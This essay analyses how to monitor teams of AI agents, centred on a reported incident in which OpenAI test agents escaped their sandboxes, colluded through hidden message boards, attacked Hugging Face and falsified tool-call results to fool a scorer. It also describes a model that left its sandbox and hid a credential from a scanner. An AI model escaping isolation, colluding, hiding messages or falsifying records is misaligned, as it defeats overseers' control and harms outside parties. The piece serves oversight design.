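A test with planted faults covers only failures that somebody has thought of. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI failed in a way the company had not prepared for. About 1,200 agents that should have worked alone found a way to exchange messages, formed a team and started attacking other companies' systems. Most of their messages and much of their reasoning survive, so investigators could work out what a monitor might have detected and when.

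### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. From 7 July, its researchers launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox meant to keep it off the internet and away from the other agents. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details, but METR states that the removals did not affect its conclusions. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models.

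The incident began with tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in the internal service they all used to download software packages, and on 8 July they began leaving messages there. Three hours after the first message on what became the main message board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

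By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked. They believed the program would check their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI had not set it up to do so.

The agents divided the work much as a designed team would. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents wrote HOLD to reserve a shared resource and VETO to block a proposal. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others information. But the agents weren't always well organised. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds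 to object.

### Three warnings before the attack

| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a first file to the package service | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports |
| 12 May | Left a first message, asking for a missing file | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access at about this time |
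| 27 June | Probed the internal network | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that used the service as a message board |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it |
| 8 July | Set up new message boards on the rebuilt service | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which shut them out on 13 July |
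| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raised an alert |

People at OpenAI thus had evidence of a problem three times before the attack. On 27 June, responders even knew about the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. They apparently had no rule that made contact between isolated agents a reason to stop.

On 5 July, responders treated the case as a break-in to one service. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the route the agents had used, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand what it meant. The repair removed the old messages, but new agents with impossible tasks had the same reason to write to one another and did so within a day.

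Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. OpenAI writes, more mildly, that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Monitoring the agents' reasoning would probably have exposed what they were doing, but OpenAI had concentrated that monitoring on internal coding work and was not applying it to these tests.

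Hugging Face detected the attack but did not know who was behind it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and recognised an autonomous agent system, but did not know which model powered it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, having reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. The companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

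### A team that no model contained

A team monitor checks whether the team in its model is still intact. An accurate model of the ExploitGym agents would have contained tens of thousands of one-member teams. No two agents would have shared a team plan, so the monitor would never have raised a disagreement alarm. Modelling all the agents as one team would have been worse, because the monitor would have registered a large increase in coherence on 11 July, when hundreds of agents with different tasks turned to the same project.

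The agents violated independence, the relationship in which no agent influences another. Kaminka and Tambe define relationships broadly enough to include independence, but none of the four types they monitored covers it. Mutual exclusion is the closest, but it doesn't fit because several ExploitGym agents had identical tasks and could properly take the same steps, as long as each worked them out alone.

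*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal don't manage to work together. In conflict, their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate when they shouldn't. The lost helicopters are a case of miscoordination, and the ExploitGym agents are a case of collusion. A monitor designed to detect miscoordination therefore looks for the opposite of what the ExploitGym agents did.

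Monitoring by the members themselves also failed, though for a different reason than in the helicopter teams. The agents followed one another's work closely, and many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which tried. One agent that came across an exposed private key called for urgent containment, but it posted the call on the message board. A guarantee that some member detects every failure doesn't help the operator if that member then joins in.

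### Signals of undesigned coordination

Contact between agents is the easiest signal to check. If the agents are supposed to be isolated, any contact is a failure, so the monitor needs no plan library. It records which run created each object in a shared service and which runs later read it, and raises an alarm when a run reads another run's object. An ordinary package service can trigger false alarms, because it stores a package when one agent requests it and serves the same copy to others. The monitor therefore has to distinguish genuine packages from objects that agents made up. This check would have detected the first exchanges in May, two months before the attack.

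Similar behaviour is weaker evidence that agents are communicating. The agents were mostly copies of one model with similar tasks, so they could have the same idea without any contact. METR believes, for example, that two agents separately invented a personal mailbox on the board, about five hours apart. A rise in similarity is a reason to look at the runs more closely, but it doesn't show that the agents are in contact.

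Long random strings are much better evidence, because two agents won't invent the same password by chance. If a 20-character key turns up in two runs, the runs have a common source. That source may be a public web page that both agents found, and the monitor can check the logs to see whether it was. The matching also takes little computation. The monitor can keep an index of the unusual strings each run has used and look up every new one, instead of comparing all of the roughly 50 million pairs that ten thousand agents form. A similar match between credentials connected the two companies' investigations on 20 July.

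An agent that acts against its own interest also deserves attention. Agents on the board gave up their chance of completing their tasks because others asked them to, and nothing in their instructions explained this. To detect such behaviour, a person or a language model has to compare the action with the task. They would have found clearer evidence in the agents' reasoning, where one agent wrote "We've found other agents!" when it discovered the board.

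The monitor also has to keep watching after the runs end, because later agents can find what a team left behind and continue its activity. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that the earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. METR also saw a later wave of agents rediscover the main board and adopt the first wave's habits.

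### When the agents can falsify the record

Overseer relied on agents telling one another the truth and on having access to their messages. The first assumption held surprisingly well among the ExploitGym agents, who needed reliable information from one another. Anyone who had read the board would have learned a great deal. The agents wanted to deceive the scoring program rather than one another, and they did so by manipulating the evidence about their actions.

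METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified tool calls, so that the record showed results the stated commands had not produced. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The usual advice to check an agent's claims against the log of its tool calls is therefore sound only if the agent cannot alter the log.

OpenAI, by contrast, writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may concern different things, since a record can contain a false result without having been edited. METR found no agent that had succeeded in editing its earlier record, and the preparations for each falsified call remained visible. But METR did see results that were false when they were written in the transcripts OpenAI gave it.

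The assumption about visible channels failed completely. The agents had no official channel, so a monitor that covered only official ones would have caught none of their messages. They wrote messages in folder names, which a monitor that checks only file contents would miss. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the forbidden messages sent through the package service, but agents also used other parts of that service and websites outside the company. An operator can't list every possible channel in advance, but it can list the places where agents are allowed to write and raise an alarm when one writes anywhere else.

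The agents' stated reasoning was the most candid evidence. METR noticed that agents eager to falsify their actions showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, perhaps because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. Nobody can count on this in future models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes testing the company's models for "monitorability", meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

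### What OpenAI changed

One change began before OpenAI knew about the attack. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes another model, built to work alone for very long periods. Its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, the chat program the company uses, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published them on a public website. In another case, it disguised a credential so that an automatic scanner would not recognise it. Each step the model took could look acceptable by itself.

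OpenAI stopped internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of an agent's actions, called a trajectory. The monitor looks for signs that the agent is getting round a restriction, and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work continues. OpenAI then tested the monitor by repeating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It caught considerably more misbehaviour than the earlier safeguards, and OpenAI rated everything it missed as low severity. Other people might have given a higher rating to one of the misses, a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out.

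A monitor of this kind follows one session. It could have caught many ExploitGym agents individually, since each had to leave its own task to join the attack. But the board's first organiser handed its notes to a second agent with a larger budget, and no single session contained the whole project, so an operator has to connect the sessions to see all of it.

In its August report, OpenAI promised to monitor reasoning and actions in training runs and tests as well. Its planned list of triggers for escalation includes unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the staff on call on 27 June would have had to justify letting the run continue.

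NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes the system as it stood on 29 October. Small classifiers first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. A language model then reviews the conversation and tool calls of anything they flag, and an investigating agent examines the serious cases in detail. Training runs of the most advanced models and OpenAI's internal coding work skip the classifiers, because of how sensitive these are, and go straight to the reviewing model. Elsewhere, a random 5% of what the classifiers pass also gets a review, which works better against groups than against single agents. If the classifiers miss one agent, it has a 5% chance of a review. If they miss one piece of activity from each of 53 agents, the chance that at least one gets a review is

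$$1-0.95^{53}\approx 93\%$$

assuming that the system samples each piece separately. The reviewer must then recognise what it is reading.

When OpenAI replayed the July activity through the new system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The breach began on 11 July, so the alert would probably have come on 9 or 10 July, roughly a day after the agents set up their board. The replay is therefore evidence that the system detects an escape, but not that it detects a team while it is forming. OpenAI also knew the incident thoroughly when it ran the test.

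An incident in September is better evidence, because nobody knew about it beforehand. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. This is one success, apparently with a single agent, and it doesn't show how often the monitor raises false alarms.

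Two further tests come closer to the problem of teams that nobody designed. OpenAI now has groups of its strongest models try to escape or to contact agents they should be isolated from, which amounts to deliberately introducing the fault the company missed in July. RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* ("AI can break into a system from within") reports that METR and Redwood Research also tested the safeguards for three weeks and found several weaknesses.

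### Before a monitor counts as oversight

A monitor only produces alarms. To oversee the team, the operator must also be able to tell which agents each alarm involves, trust the evidence behind it and stop the team.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) compares three sources of information: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Monitoring and logs are of limited use without identifiers. Until early July, OpenAI's agents shared one login for the package service, which makes it hard to tell from the service's records which agent did what. The agents eventually had trouble identifying each other too. After one accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of 13 July at least 19 had published keys for checking those signatures.

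The framework, not the agent, should issue a new identifier for each run and attach it to every request. In the invented coding team, Coder A and Coder B would have separate accounts even though they run on the same model. Identifiers are less useful once an agent leaves its operator's systems. The ExploitGym agents used other people's credentials at Hugging Face and had no reason to identify themselves. If most legitimate agents carried identifiers, automated traffic without one would at least stand out.

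Logs have to go back to the start of a failure, which may be months before anyone investigates it. OpenAI began its investigation in earnest on 20 July, 91 days after the first file and 69 days after the first message. An operator that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the first 61 days of records by then. The logs also need an exact time for every action. METR's transcripts had none, so its researchers reconstructed the order of events and used 20 exact times from OpenAI to check their method. Most of the transcripts also lacked some activity, partly because the agents' environments had reset and erased recent entries. To prevent such losses, a program outside the sandbox should copy each entry as it occurs.

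The agents must not be able to change the monitor or the logs. On 19 July they read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The monitor's credentials should therefore be kept in a separate system that agents cannot reach from their environments. A second, independent record makes falsification harder, because an agent would have to alter both records in the same way. RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI's investigating agents compare transcripts with network logs for this purpose.

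A monitor that is a language model also needs some independence from the agents. METR had too much material to read by hand, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that the model had misled the researchers on purpose.

A named person must have the authority to stop the team without asking permission, and somebody must cover for that person at night. Both need to know in advance which events call for a stop. On 27 June, an alert led to an investigation, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Both people also need a working way to stop everything at once. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the affected family of models by 23 July, three days after identifying the problem, and then found one more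 version running on 29 July. An operator should practise the shutdown, for instance by stopping a harmless team and checking that every member has stopped.

When a team spans several organisations, they should agree before anything goes wrong on a contact at each organisation, which records each one keeps, how quickly it hands them over and who may stop which agents. The agreement also has to work between organisations that don't know they share a problem. Hugging Face had traces of an attacker and OpenAI had the attacker's files, but they took four days after the public disclosure to match them. A register of contacts for agent operators would have let Hugging Face send the account names and addresses it had found to the likely companies on the first day.

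Outside investigators need access too. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that independent researchers examine such incidents, including whether instances of a model colluded. These researchers could start much sooner if the operator set the terms of access in advance.

### Legal duties

The strictest operating rules in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Under Article 14, they must be designed so that people can notice anomalies and interrupt them. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system according to its instructions for use, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Deployers must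 also inform the provider and the authorities if they find a serious incident.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

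The Act regulates systems and has no separate category for teams of agents. A team that one company deploys for one purpose could probably count as a single system, and the Act's logging and oversight duties would then cover the whole team. That reading is harder to apply to agents from several companies, or to separate systems that begin to cooperate on their own. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors that arise from interaction with other systems. The technical documentation must also describe how a system interacts with other AI systems, but both requirements rely on someone knowing about the interaction.

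Many teams fall outside these duties; one that writes software for an online shop, for example, would not normally be high-risk. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so its high-risk rules would not have covered the ExploitGym runs.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is voluntary but deals with agents directly. It recommends that organisations limit what agents can do, keep people accountable for them and monitor them after deployment. It also recommends that developers test agents together as well as individually, because new problems can arise when they interact. This guidance is closer to what a team monitor needs than the European rules are, but advice on testing a known group of agents doesn't cover groups that form by accident.

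### Privacy and cost

Keeping complete logs creates risks. The coding team's transcripts could contain customers' names and invoices, and an agent's messages may quote a private document it has just read. Chan and colleagues also discuss how visibility measures could concentrate power in the organisations that hold the information. Logs can also attract intruders. The ExploitGym agents went to Hugging Face partly because they hoped to find records of other agents' runs.

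An operator can reduce these risks by storing less. The contact check needs only the identifiers of the two runs, the object and the time. The operator can keep this record for a year and delete the full text much sooner, unless an alarm gives a reason to keep it. The monitor can store unusual strings in a scrambled form that it can still match. These measures don't remove the conflict, because interpreting an alarm usually means reading the text. The operator should therefore limit who may read it and record each time they do.

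Companies also want to protect trade secrets. OpenAI let METR's team read complete transcripts but publish only 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, so METR paraphrased the rest. This is a workable compromise, although readers have to trust the paraphrases.

Routine monitoring can cost much less per run than METR's investigation, which used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days on roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 per transcript. Few operators could pay that for every run, but METR was reconstructing a complicated incident and went repeatedly through transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens. Routine monitoring can begin with checks that need no language model, such as those for forbidden writes and shared strings, and limit the expensive reading to the runs they flag.

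False alarms and pauses add to the burden of monitoring. OpenAI says the first version of its trajectory monitor was deliberately cautious and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. An operator can decide how much of this burden to accept based on what the agents can reach. A team that can edit only a copy of some code, with no internet access and no shared service, needs little more than a log and a weekly check. Once its agents can write to a service that other agents read, the operator should also run the contact check and have someone available to stop the team at night.
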